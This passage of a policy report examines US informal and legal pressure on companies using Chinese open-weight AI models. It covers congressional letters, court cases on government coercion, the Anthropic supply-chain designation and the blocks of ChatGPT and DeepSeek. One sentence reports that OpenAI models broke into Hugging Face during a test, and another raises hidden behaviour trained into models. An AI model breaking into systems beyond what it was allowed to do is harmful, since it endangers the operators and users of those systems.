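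DoorDash could therefore have dropped most of its Chinese models within days of getting the letter. News accounts of the House report mention no plan to do so at DoorDash or Airbnb. Airbnb declined to comment on the report, and DoorDash did not respond to reporters. Both may be reconsidering in private, and a company under investigation might prefer to wait for the report before changing anything.

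Only Anysphere told the committees it might change course. The committees wrote that the company planned to "explore phasing out" its Chinese open-weight models, citing "geopolitical risk." Constantin (2026) points out in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that this plan is exploratory, with no decision or timetable.

Anysphere seems to have been in no hurry to stop using a Chinese model. On 18 May, 19 days after the chairmen's letter, it released a successor to the model they had asked about. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states openly that the new model starts from the same Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5. The company had probably finished most of the work by the time the letter arrived, but it could have delayed the release or left out the base model's name. Composer 2's Chinese base had become widely known only after an independent developer identified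 it.

### Cursor's other reasons

Anysphere was already planning to replace Kimi for reasons unrelated to Congress. In April, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, obtained the right to buy Anysphere for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for their work together. The chairmen wrote on April 29, so the deal almost certainly came first. Cursor announced that a shortage of computing power had held back its training and that it would now use SpaceX's machines. In the May release, it said the two companies were training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total computing power. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, suggested that Cursor might not rely on Moonshot for much longer.

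SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor in June (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). In July its AI division released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*), and the purchase closed in mid-August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). By November, Cursor belonged to a company that makes its own models and has an obvious interest in putting them into Cursor. A company in that position, asked by a congressional committee about its Chinese model, would have a strong reason to say it was considering replacing that model.

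"Geopolitical risk" is also ambiguous. It could mean trouble with Washington, which enterprise pressure is supposed to make companies fear, or equally trouble with Beijing, which has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Beijing imposed such restrictions, Anysphere could keep using the copy of Kimi K2.5 it already has but would need another base for the next version.

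The purchase may also have made Cursor easier to pressure. SpaceX launches satellites for the Pentagon and astronauts for NASA, so a rule against contractors using Chinese models, such as the one Cotton proposed, would matter far more to SpaceX than to an independent startup. If so, the change of owner and the pressure both contributed to the plan, and their effects can't be cleanly separated.

On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop providing its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI says it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI and SpaceX compete in AI, so this is one rival's account of another. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, losing an American supplier gives Cursor a reason to keep using Kimi, which nobody can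 withdraw, until its own model is good enough. If Cursor gave up Kimi before it had an equally good replacement, that would be clearer evidence of government pressure.

### What three companies cannot show

The committees called their three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". They chose companies that were known to use Chinese models, at least two of which had talked about it publicly. The DoorDash letter cites an X post by co-founder Andy Fang, and the Airbnb letter quotes Airbnb's own praise of Qwen. A company that considered a Chinese model but dropped the idea after reading about the investigation would not appear in the report. The fact that these three companies kept using Chinese models therefore doesn't rule out that many others were deterred.

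Companies may also have learned from the choice of cases that talking about Chinese models attracts letters. The committees' first finding was that much of the use is hard to track. If companies now stop mentioning it, it will be even harder to track, and a decline in announcements will look like a decline in use.

The cases are also a poor test of Ball's forecast, which was about regulated enterprises. Bank examiners do not supervise rental sites, delivery apps or coding tools. Congressional chairmen, a senator, the Treasury secretary and three security agencies led the campaign, which did not include the kind of Federal Reserve bulletin Ball imagined. A proper test would compare which AI models banks, insurers and utilities used before and after such a bulletin, but the committees did not choose any of these companies as a case study.

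Figures on use end too early to show whether informal pressure changes what companies use. Ramp's spending data end in July, before most of the campaign. They also miss companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, which run Chinese models on American infrastructure and pay the developers nothing. In the year before the House report, Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading repository of open models, but an engineer can download a model and never use it.

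Some of the campaign's figures are doubtful. Cotton, citing a paper from a congressional advisory commission on China, wrote that by one estimate nearly 80 percent of American startups build applications on Chinese models. A similar figure that circulated in 2025 came from the investor Martin Casado and covered only the minority of startups that already used open models. If the 80 percent has the same origin, the true share of all startups is perhaps a fifth, which would still be a lot of companies for officials to write to individually.

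### Huawei and ZTE

The chairmen's main precedent is telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that the equipment posed a direct threat to American networks. In a foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen explain that some carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The chairmen see the same pattern in cheap drones from the Chinese maker DJI, which police forces, farmers and federal agencies bought in large numbers before the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

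The 2012 warning came early but failed with the small carriers, which weighs against the chairmen's conclusion that Washington should act earlier. A rural telephone company with thin margins and few customers gained a good deal from cheaper equipment, and the warning carried no penalty. The government got that equipment removed only after it barred carriers in 2019 from spending federal subsidies on it, then passed a law and paid for the replacements.

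Informal pressure did work on the large carriers. In 2010, while Sprint, then one of the biggest, was choosing suppliers for a network upgrade, Commerce Secretary Gary Locke called the head of the company to voice concern. Sprint excluded both Chinese companies. In 2018 AT&T dropped a plan to sell a Huawei phone after members of Congress objected. Carriers of that size hold government contracts and need federal approval for their mergers and radio licences, so they have reason to take a call from a cabinet secretary seriously. Ball expected a similar split for AI, with large regulated companies backing away while small ones carry on.

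Models differ from telecoms equipment in ways that help both sides of the argument. Companies can replace most models quickly, as DoorDash's estimate shows, and without physical work on towers. If Congress banned Chinese models in 2029, many users could comply within days and the rest within months, so waiting is less risky than it was with Huawei. The chairmen reply that renamed models are hard to trace, but that is a better argument for the bill of materials than for pressing Airbnb, which knows exactly which models it runs.

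The chairmen also expect Chinese developers to exploit any dependence they create. They point out that these developers are losing large sums with state support, that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms, and that researchers at a Chinese state academy have described a strategy of cheap exports and lasting attachment. The risk is fairly low for a company that stays on the version it downloaded, but greater for one that needs a newer base model whenever it upgrades its product.

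Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, welcomed the report. He told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies would neglect security and safety, as they always had, to get "a lower front end cost". If he is right, letters and warnings will not be enough, so his argument supports a binding rule.

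### Who gains

Critics of the campaign think it protects American laboratories more than American security. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI from outside, wrote in July that the leading closed laboratories, which he called a duopoly, wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies had suggested a way to ban open-source models. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told reporters that he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, but his denial does not cover what lobbyists or allies did. The Axios source is anonymous, however, and Sacks has long opposed regulation that might favour the largest laboratories.

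The House committees also relied partly on frontier AI developers, consulting them and citing one developer's tests of a Chinese model's hacking abilities. An American developer that sells access to its own models would gain if Chinese models looked dangerous. That doesn't make the evidence wrong, and few others could have supplied it.

The chairmen's recommendations do not fit the accusation very well, though. Their first group of proposals is about building American open-weight models, which would compete with OpenAI and Anthropic on price just as Qwen does. Cotton also wants such models, and his ban on contractors is partly a way to guarantee them some customers. Asking for these models would be odd if the whole purpose were to protect closed laboratories.

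Pressure takes effect as soon as a company's lawyers get nervous, but a competitive American open model takes a great deal of money and perhaps years to build. Bot Mutiny reports that the highest-ranked American open-weight model stood tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. A company that gave up Qwen in November 2026 therefore had to accept a weaker American open model or pay an American laboratory for a closed one, and many would choose the closed one. Until a competitive American open model exists, the closed laboratories gain customers whether or not the chairmen intend it.

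Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, told Axios in August that the administration seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition. That would explain why the White House left open models out of its framework while Bessent was threatening their developers. Companies therefore got conflicting signals. DoorDash received a letter from Congress in July, but a few weeks later it could read that the White House framework placed no restriction on open models already released, though officials had not yet decided what to do about Chinese ones. Since the models were presumably saving it money and nothing required it to stop using them, DoorDash could reasonably wait before making a change.

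## What legal limits does pressure on companies meet?

American courts limit what officials can do, mainly by protecting speech and by holding agencies to the powers and procedures that Congress and the Constitution set. These limits constrain formal orders much more than warnings. The House chairmen's letter to Airbnb, for example, contained questions but no orders, so the company had nothing to ask a judge to strike down. Most companies under informal pressure are in the same position.

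### Coercion through third parties

In 1956 Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people from obscene publications. It could not ban books or prosecute anyone, so it wrote to book distributors, listing titles it found objectionable, thanking them in advance for their cooperation and reminding them that it could recommend prosecution. The local police also got the lists, and an officer would visit to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor returned its unsold copies, and four publishers sued. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled for the publishers. The justices reasoned that the distributor had not complied voluntarily and that the commission had suppressed books without any court finding them obscene.

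In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied this reasoning to Maria Vullo, who ran the New York department that supervises banks and insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that Vullo had privately offered to overlook violations by Lloyd's, the insurance market, if it stopped insuring gun groups. Vullo also sent banks and insurers guidance on the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA. The Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog (2024) recounts that three firms, including Lloyd's, settled with the state over their insurance business, and that Vullo and Governor Andrew Cuomo publicly urged others to drop the NRA.

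The US Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's case go ahead. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not "use the power of the State to punish or suppress disfavored expression" (quoted in JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling*, 2024). The test is whether a reasonable person would take the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges usually look at the official's wording and tone, their power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

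Although the NRA won on the principle, it lost the case because the appeals court later held Vullo immune. The Wikipedia article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* explains that earlier cases had not clearly covered pressure on businesses that were neither speakers nor publishers. A similar difference could matter for AI. A repository such as Hugging Face, which distributes models to the public, resembles the book distributors in Rhode Island, while a bank that uses Qwen to sort its mail looks more like the insurers in the NRA case.

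Challengers also need standing, the right to bring a case, and the Supreme Court made that hard to establish in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held 6–3 that they lacked standing. To stop future pressure, they had to show that a specific platform would probably soon restrict a specific plaintiff because of a specific official's actions. They had not shown this, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before officials got involved.

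Moonshot would have the same difficulty if it sued because Cursor stopped using Kimi. Cursor's new owner makes competing models and would have had reason to drop Kimi even if Congress had never written. Companies often have several reasons for changing suppliers, and they seldom record that fear of an official was one of them. The company under pressure could show the harm most easily, but it usually wants to stay on good terms with the government, which gives it a reason not to sue. The NRA had better evidence than most plaintiffs will get, including a regulator's letters and signed settlements.

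### A letter, an advisory and a threat

The House chairmen's letters are the least open to legal challenge of the three kinds of pressure. In 2023 a federal appeals court considered a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren told Amazon that its search results were promoting a misleading book about Covid-19. The court drew the line between coercion and persuasion that the Congressional Research Service quotes, and found that Warren had only tried to persuade. She could not penalise Amazon on her own. Committee chairmen can issue subpoenas, but they cannot fine Airbnb or put it on a list. The Constitution also protects members of Congress from being sued over their legislative work.

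An advisory carries more legal risk if it comes from the recipient's own regulator. The September advisory on distillation came from the FBI and two agencies that do not supervise ordinary companies, and it described findings without threatening anyone who used the models. The Federal Reserve bulletin that Ball imagined would come from an agency that examines banks, so it would closely resemble Vullo's guidance letters. The main difference is that Vullo allegedly wanted to punish the NRA for its views, while the Federal Reserve would be warning about backdoors. A challenger would need to show that the security concern was a pretext.

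Officials could supply that evidence themselves. Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* reproduces a CNBC report from July 2026 in which a State Department spokesperson said that Chinese models "are designed to advance Beijing's narratives". A regulator that gave banks this reason would be objecting to the content of the models' answers. Writing only about data and malicious code would be much safer.

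An explicit threat of listing is the kind of pressure most open to legal challenge, because it names the consequence and comes from someone with the power to impose it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's July warning about sanctions and the Entity List was explicit enough that *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) concluded that some Chinese companies seemed certain to be listed. But Bessent was threatening the developers over copying. Foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020, and a penalty for copying has little to do with speech. The government's legal position would be much weaker if it told an American repository to remove Kimi K3 or face a penalty, because the repository has First Amendment rights of its own. The Court has also recognised Americans' right to receive publications from abroad since a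 1965 case about foreign political mail.

### Are model weights speech?

Courts have not settled whether a model's weights are speech, which partly determines how much these protections help its distributors. The argument that weights are speech starts from the encryption cases of the 1990s. The judges in Bernstein's case never finally decided whether code is speech, but in 2000 another federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Researchers similarly publish weights alongside papers, and others study, alter and republish them.

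The reply is that people write source code partly for other people to read, while a training process sets a model's weights. Hardly anyone could say what a given parameter in Kimi K3 means, and almost everyone who downloads the weights wants to run them. On this view, weights are more like a machine part than an article about the machine.

Courts can also accept part of each argument. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court in New York agreed that a short program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban was aimed at what the program did on a computer. To defend such a rule, the government only needs to show that it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. Courts would probably treat model weights similarly, which would leave room for a rule against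 hosting models with proven backdoors. A rule that banned Chinese models for spreading propaganda would face a much stricter test.

In 2026 no law banned open weights, so whether a ban would violate the First Amendment was still a hypothetical question. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who studies Chinese technology policy, said in the CNBC report that a ban "could enter into first amendment speech issues", though this was more a caution than a worked-out legal opinion. Judges have generally been hesitant about AI and speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

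A total ban would be the hardest version to defend, since it would also stop uses that have nothing to do with the government's concerns. Uren gives an example from July 2026. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face couldn't use leading American models to analyse the attack because of their safeguards, so it ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A judge deciding whether a ban restricts more than it needs to would hear about cases like this.

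### Informational materials

A second protection is an exemption in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The Commerce Department's supply-chain rules and most Treasury sanctions rest on IEEPA. In 1988 Congress exempted "informational materials", and in 1994 it widened the exemption to cover them in any format. The president may not use IEEPA to regulate their import or export, even indirectly. The statute's examples include books, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds.

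The Treasury applies the exemption only to material that already exists in finished form. A weights file that anyone can download fits that description fairly well, but a hosted service fits it badly because the operator produces a new answer for each customer. The government could still argue that a model is a tool and that Congress meant the exemption for publications. If the exemption does cover weights, it weakens the supply-chain rules for copies that companies run themselves, where those rules looked strongest.

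The exemption has already helped stop one campaign against foreign software. In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. The Commerce Department's rules would have barred app stores from offering either app and American companies from hosting or carrying its traffic. On 19 September a judge in San Francisco blocked the WeChat rules on First Amendment grounds, because many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for the app. Eight days later a judge in Washington blocked the ban on new TikTok downloads, hours before it was due to start, finding that it indirectly restricted the exchange of informational materials, in this case users' videos. Courts blocked other TikTok rules that autumn, and President Biden withdrew both orders in 2021.

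### TikTok goes dark

Congress avoided the exemption by passing a new law in April 2024. Under the law, app stores and hosting companies would face fines of up to $5,000 for each American user they helped to access TikTok, unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold the app. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum fine was around $850 billion.

The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, without dissent. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and used the same moderate test as in the DVD case. The justices accepted that Congress had a good reason unrelated to speech, to stop China from collecting data on 170 million Americans. They stressed that the ruling was narrow.

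That reasoning would support a law against DeepSeek's or Moonshot's hosted services, which send users' prompts to China. It gives much less support to a ban on weights, which can run on American servers without sending anything to China. To justify a ban on weights, Congress would have to show evidence of another danger, such as hidden behaviour in the models or dependence on Chinese suppliers.

The law was due to take effect on 19 January. The outgoing Biden administration said it would leave enforcement to its successor, but the law still carried penalties, and TikTok said its service providers needed a firmer assurance. TikTok shut off American users late on 18 January, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. Trump promised the next day that companies would not be punished, and the service began to return within hours. Apple and Google restored the app on 13 February, after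 the attorney general had written to them. Trump repeatedly extended the pause in enforcement until a joint venture, with ByteDance as a minority shareholder, took over the American business in January 2026.

TikTok's overnight shutdown is probably the clearest case of the government stopping a popular foreign service by threatening intermediaries. Doing so required a statute with enormous fines. The intermediaries differed in how much they trusted a promise not to enforce the statute. The hosting companies resumed service within a day, while the app stores waited more than three weeks.

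### Companies on a list

Officials can also label a company a security risk and leave its customers to decide how to respond. In January 2021 the Defense Department put Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, on a list of companies linked to the Chinese military, and an executive order barred Americans from investing in companies on the list. Xiaomi's shares fell by about a tenth in a day. In March a federal judge suspended the listing because the evidence was so weak. The evidence included Xiaomi's investment in AI and fifth-generation mobile networks, and an award its founder had received for services to Chinese socialism. In May the department stopped defending the listing and removed the company.

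Congress has since replaced that list with the 1260H list. An update on 8 June 2026 added dozens of companies, including some in AI, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). Listed companies cannot sell to the Defense Department, and the list is also meant to warn everyone else about them. The court opinion in *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) compares a listing to a scarlet letter. On 7 August, the judge suspended the listing of WuXi, a Chinese biotechnology company, because all three of the department's reasons had factual flaws (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

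Two appeals decided later that month show how much depends on the kind of harm. DJI, the Chinese drone maker, complained that it had received no notice before its listing and had lost two large American customers because of it. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Garcia rejected that complaint. Losing some business was not enough, because DJI still led the market, and its lawyers had not argued that the legal ban on selling to the government was itself an injury. (DJI did win on a different point, about the evidence that it contributed to China's defence industry.)

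Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, did make the argument about government contracts, and it won four days later. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the court held that being legally shut out of those contracts, on top of the damage to its reputation, was enough to entitle Hesai to a chance to respond. The government must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it, unless the government has a specific reason to act first.

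Pressure on companies mostly causes the kind of harm that DJI described. If a warning drove away some of Alibaba's American customers for Qwen without any formal ban, Alibaba would have very little to challenge in court. A laboratory with no American business might not even be able to claim the right to a hearing. Congress has also ruled out most ordinary court review of Entity List decisions, although a company could still bring constitutional claims.

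### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented case of such pressure on an AI company involves an American company, Anthropic. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced on X that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

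Anthropic's customers reacted before it was clear what the order meant. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to express fear or confusion. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another developer's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to defence. Law firms advised military contractors to reconsider their ties to Anthropic. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) sets out these details, which came from Anthropic's witnesses and which the government did not dispute. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but Judge Rita Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures by then.

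Lin, a judge in San Francisco, issued that suspension on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it, and cited *Vullo* to reject the argument that a dispute about business terms cannot involve speech. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin still treated it as a real order, partly because the department could enforce it by quietly refusing future contracts.

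The evidence about the technology is also relevant to Chinese models. Hegseth's department had claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. It turned out that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and that the model does not change by itself. The same is true of a copy of Kimi on an American server. Its developer could not disable or alter it remotely, but might have trained hidden behaviour into it beforehand. Officials could raise that concern more easily about a developer subject to Chinese law than about Anthropic.

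Anthropic had to challenge the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in the federal appeals court in Washington. The DeepSeek order was based on the same act. On 25 September the judges upheld Anthropic's exclusion from the department's systems by two to one, finding "ample support" for the risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The act defines a supply-chain risk with words such as "sabotage" and "manipulate", which Anthropic argued imply bad intent. The majority disagreed, and CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that, on its reading, to "manipulate" a system can simply mean to control it skilfully, and the supplier's motive is irrelevant. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive acts.

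CCIA, a technology industry association that backed Anthropic in court, warns that ordinary licence terms could now count as a security risk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, reasonably argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government, while Ball joined one supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

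The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different statutes and both leave the department free to choose its own suppliers. Hegseth's order telling contractors to cut all ties went beyond that choice, and the government has stopped defending it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request.

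If the September ruling stands, DeepSeek would be unlikely to overturn its exclusion by arguing that it means no harm. The government would also find it easier to exclude other developers from federal work. But the government would still have no power under that Act to tell Airbnb which AI models to use outside federal contracts.

### Where companies cannot sue

Anthropic got its first court order 27 days after Hegseth's post, but Chinese companies have much less protection. Officials in China often give instructions by telephone or in a meeting, a practice called window guidance. The Supreme People's Court's 2018 rules exclude "administrative guidance" from the acts people can challenge in court. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and none is known to have contested the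 instruction. A company could argue that the guidance was really an order, but it might have nothing in writing to show a judge, and it would still need the same regulator's approval to offer AI services to the public.

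## What happened when countries blocked foreign AI services?

Every hosted AI service is run by a company, so a government can order that company to stop providing it or ask app stores to remove it. The companies that received such demands mostly complied within days, but many users kept using the services, at least for a while. The best evidence comes from Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for four weeks in 2023, and researchers could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries before, during and after the block.

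### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order against OpenAI under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Ten days earlier, ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The Garante also saw no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train the model. Its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision on the same service, adds that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information and had no age check, although OpenAI meant it only for users over 13.

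The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, rather than banning ChatGPT itself. OpenAI could not answer their questions without processing their data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). OpenAI then blocked users in Italy itself, the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. The order did not apply to users, so people in Italy who reached ChatGPT some other way were not breaking it. Other products built on OpenAI's models, such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, kept working.

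OpenAI had no office in the European Union at the time, so the Garante might have struggled to collect a fine. The company probably complied because the rest of the European market was at stake. It asked for a meeting on 3 April, held a video call with the regulators on 5 April, and by 7 April had asked them to lift the order.

On 11 April the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions for OpenAI, seven of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training, let people object to that use, let them correct or delete false information about themselves, and ask users in Italy for their age. The two conditions with later deadlines were a publicity campaign in the Italian media and a plan for proper age verification. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

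Losing Italian users for four weeks led OpenAI to make most of the changes the Garante wanted, but the €15 million fine the regulator imposed in November 2024 achieved nothing. The Court of Rome annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. PPC Land reports that the court found Italy had no jurisdiction over OpenAI, but did not clear the company. The court had already suspended the decision a year earlier, and the Garante had removed the text from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

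### What Italian programmers did

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used Italy's block of ChatGPT to test how much programmers depended on it. They collected the public activity of more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block began and four after. They compared the change in Italy with the change in the other three countries, a method called difference-in-differences. Any extra change in Italy is the effect of the block if activity in all four countries would otherwise have changed in the same way.

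Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall change in how much Italian programmers produced or in how often project owners accepted their work. For one routine task, resolving reported problems, the chance that a user completed it on a given day fell by about a third from its usual, very low level. Less experienced programmers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two working days without ChatGPT, but the effect then shrank. The researchers suggest that these programmers had been losing time on ChatGPT's mistakes, or that it had distracted them.

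The first version of the study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a much more dramatic result. It found that the chance of an Italian developer publishing a new software release fell by about half for two working days, but only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Even in that version, broader measures of output did not change significantly. The 2024 version has more than four times as many users and replaces that finding.

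Both versions report the same evidence that people got around the block. On its first working day, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) rose by 52 points on Google's scale, which measures their share of all searches and has a maximum of 100. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged about 21 points for the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. The number of Italians using its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9 percent, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

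Kreitmeir and Raschky take the quick fall in searches as a sign that people had found a VPN, but some may have given up instead. Searches show only that people wanted to get around the block, and the study had no daily figures on actual VPN use.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, suggests that many people did go without ChatGPT during Italy's block. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut Italian developers' output by 6.4 percent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. When it came back, they reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6 percent more. If most of them had switched to a VPN in the first week, the block should have had little effect over the whole month. Bonabi and colleagues checked whether VPNs or rival chatbots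 could have distorted their results and concluded that any effect was small.

The two studies disagree about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that less experienced developers gained the most output from ChatGPT, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that they did better without it. The study by Bonabi and colleagues is probably the better guide, because four days just before Easter is a short time to judge software work. However, their estimate averages over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT, so it implies a large effect on those who had. If a third had used it, for example, their output would have had to fall by about 19 percent. That is plausible, since an experiment at two companies found that developers with GitHub Copilot completed 26 percent more tasks, but it is a lot for a chatbot that had been out for four months.

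Financial analysts also seem to have used less AI. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues checked analysts' reports with software that detects AI-written text. They found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the block and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. The software is fallible, but its mistakes could explain the drop in AI use only if they changed when the block began, and only in Italy. An earlier version of the paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, also found that the gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares widened, which usually means that traders are less sure what a share is worth.

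### DeepSeek in the app stores

Italy acted against DeepSeek within days of its app becoming popular around the world. On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day, before the Garante had issued any order. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the reply wholly insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

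DeepSeek received much the same order as OpenAI had, but it did not block Italian users. New downloads from the two app stores stopped, but the website still worked and people who already had the app could keep using it. The measure therefore mainly affected people who had not yet tried DeepSeek. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a separate case over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. It closed the case around the turn of the year, after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings in Italian. The authority would probably not have asked for these warnings if DeepSeek had left Italy.

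South Korea got further by negotiating. After its Personal Information Protection Commission questioned DeepSeek, the company appointed a local representative and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean privacy law. It then accepted the commission's advice to suspend the app. New downloads stopped on the evening of 15 February 2025, but existing users kept their access and the website stayed open. The commission could only advise existing users not to type in personal information.

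In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. It had also sent the text of their prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. The app returned to Korean app stores on 28 April with a new privacy policy.

Most of the fall in Korean use happened before the suspension. According to the Korean analytics firm IGAWorks, the app had about 190,000 daily users on 28 January and about 75,000 a week later, eleven days before downloads stopped. Curiosity had worn off, and bad publicity about privacy may have contributed to the fall. Comparing late January with March would therefore overstate the suspension's effect.

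In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending users' data to China or meet the legal conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. A store must examine such a notice promptly. The notice does not order it to remove the app, but a store that knows it is distributing illegal content can lose its protection from liability.

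Kamp had considered a fine but doubted that anyone could collect it in China. Pressing Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores avoided that problem. This was almost purely enterprise pressure, since the regulator left the decision to the two American companies. Neither announced a removal in the weeks that followed. Both had dropped TikTok in the United States when a law threatened them with huge fines, but a notice from one regional regulator was apparently not enough to make them remove this app.

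All these measures applied to DeepSeek's own app, and none stopped European or Korean companies from running downloaded copies of DeepSeek's model weights.

### China and American models

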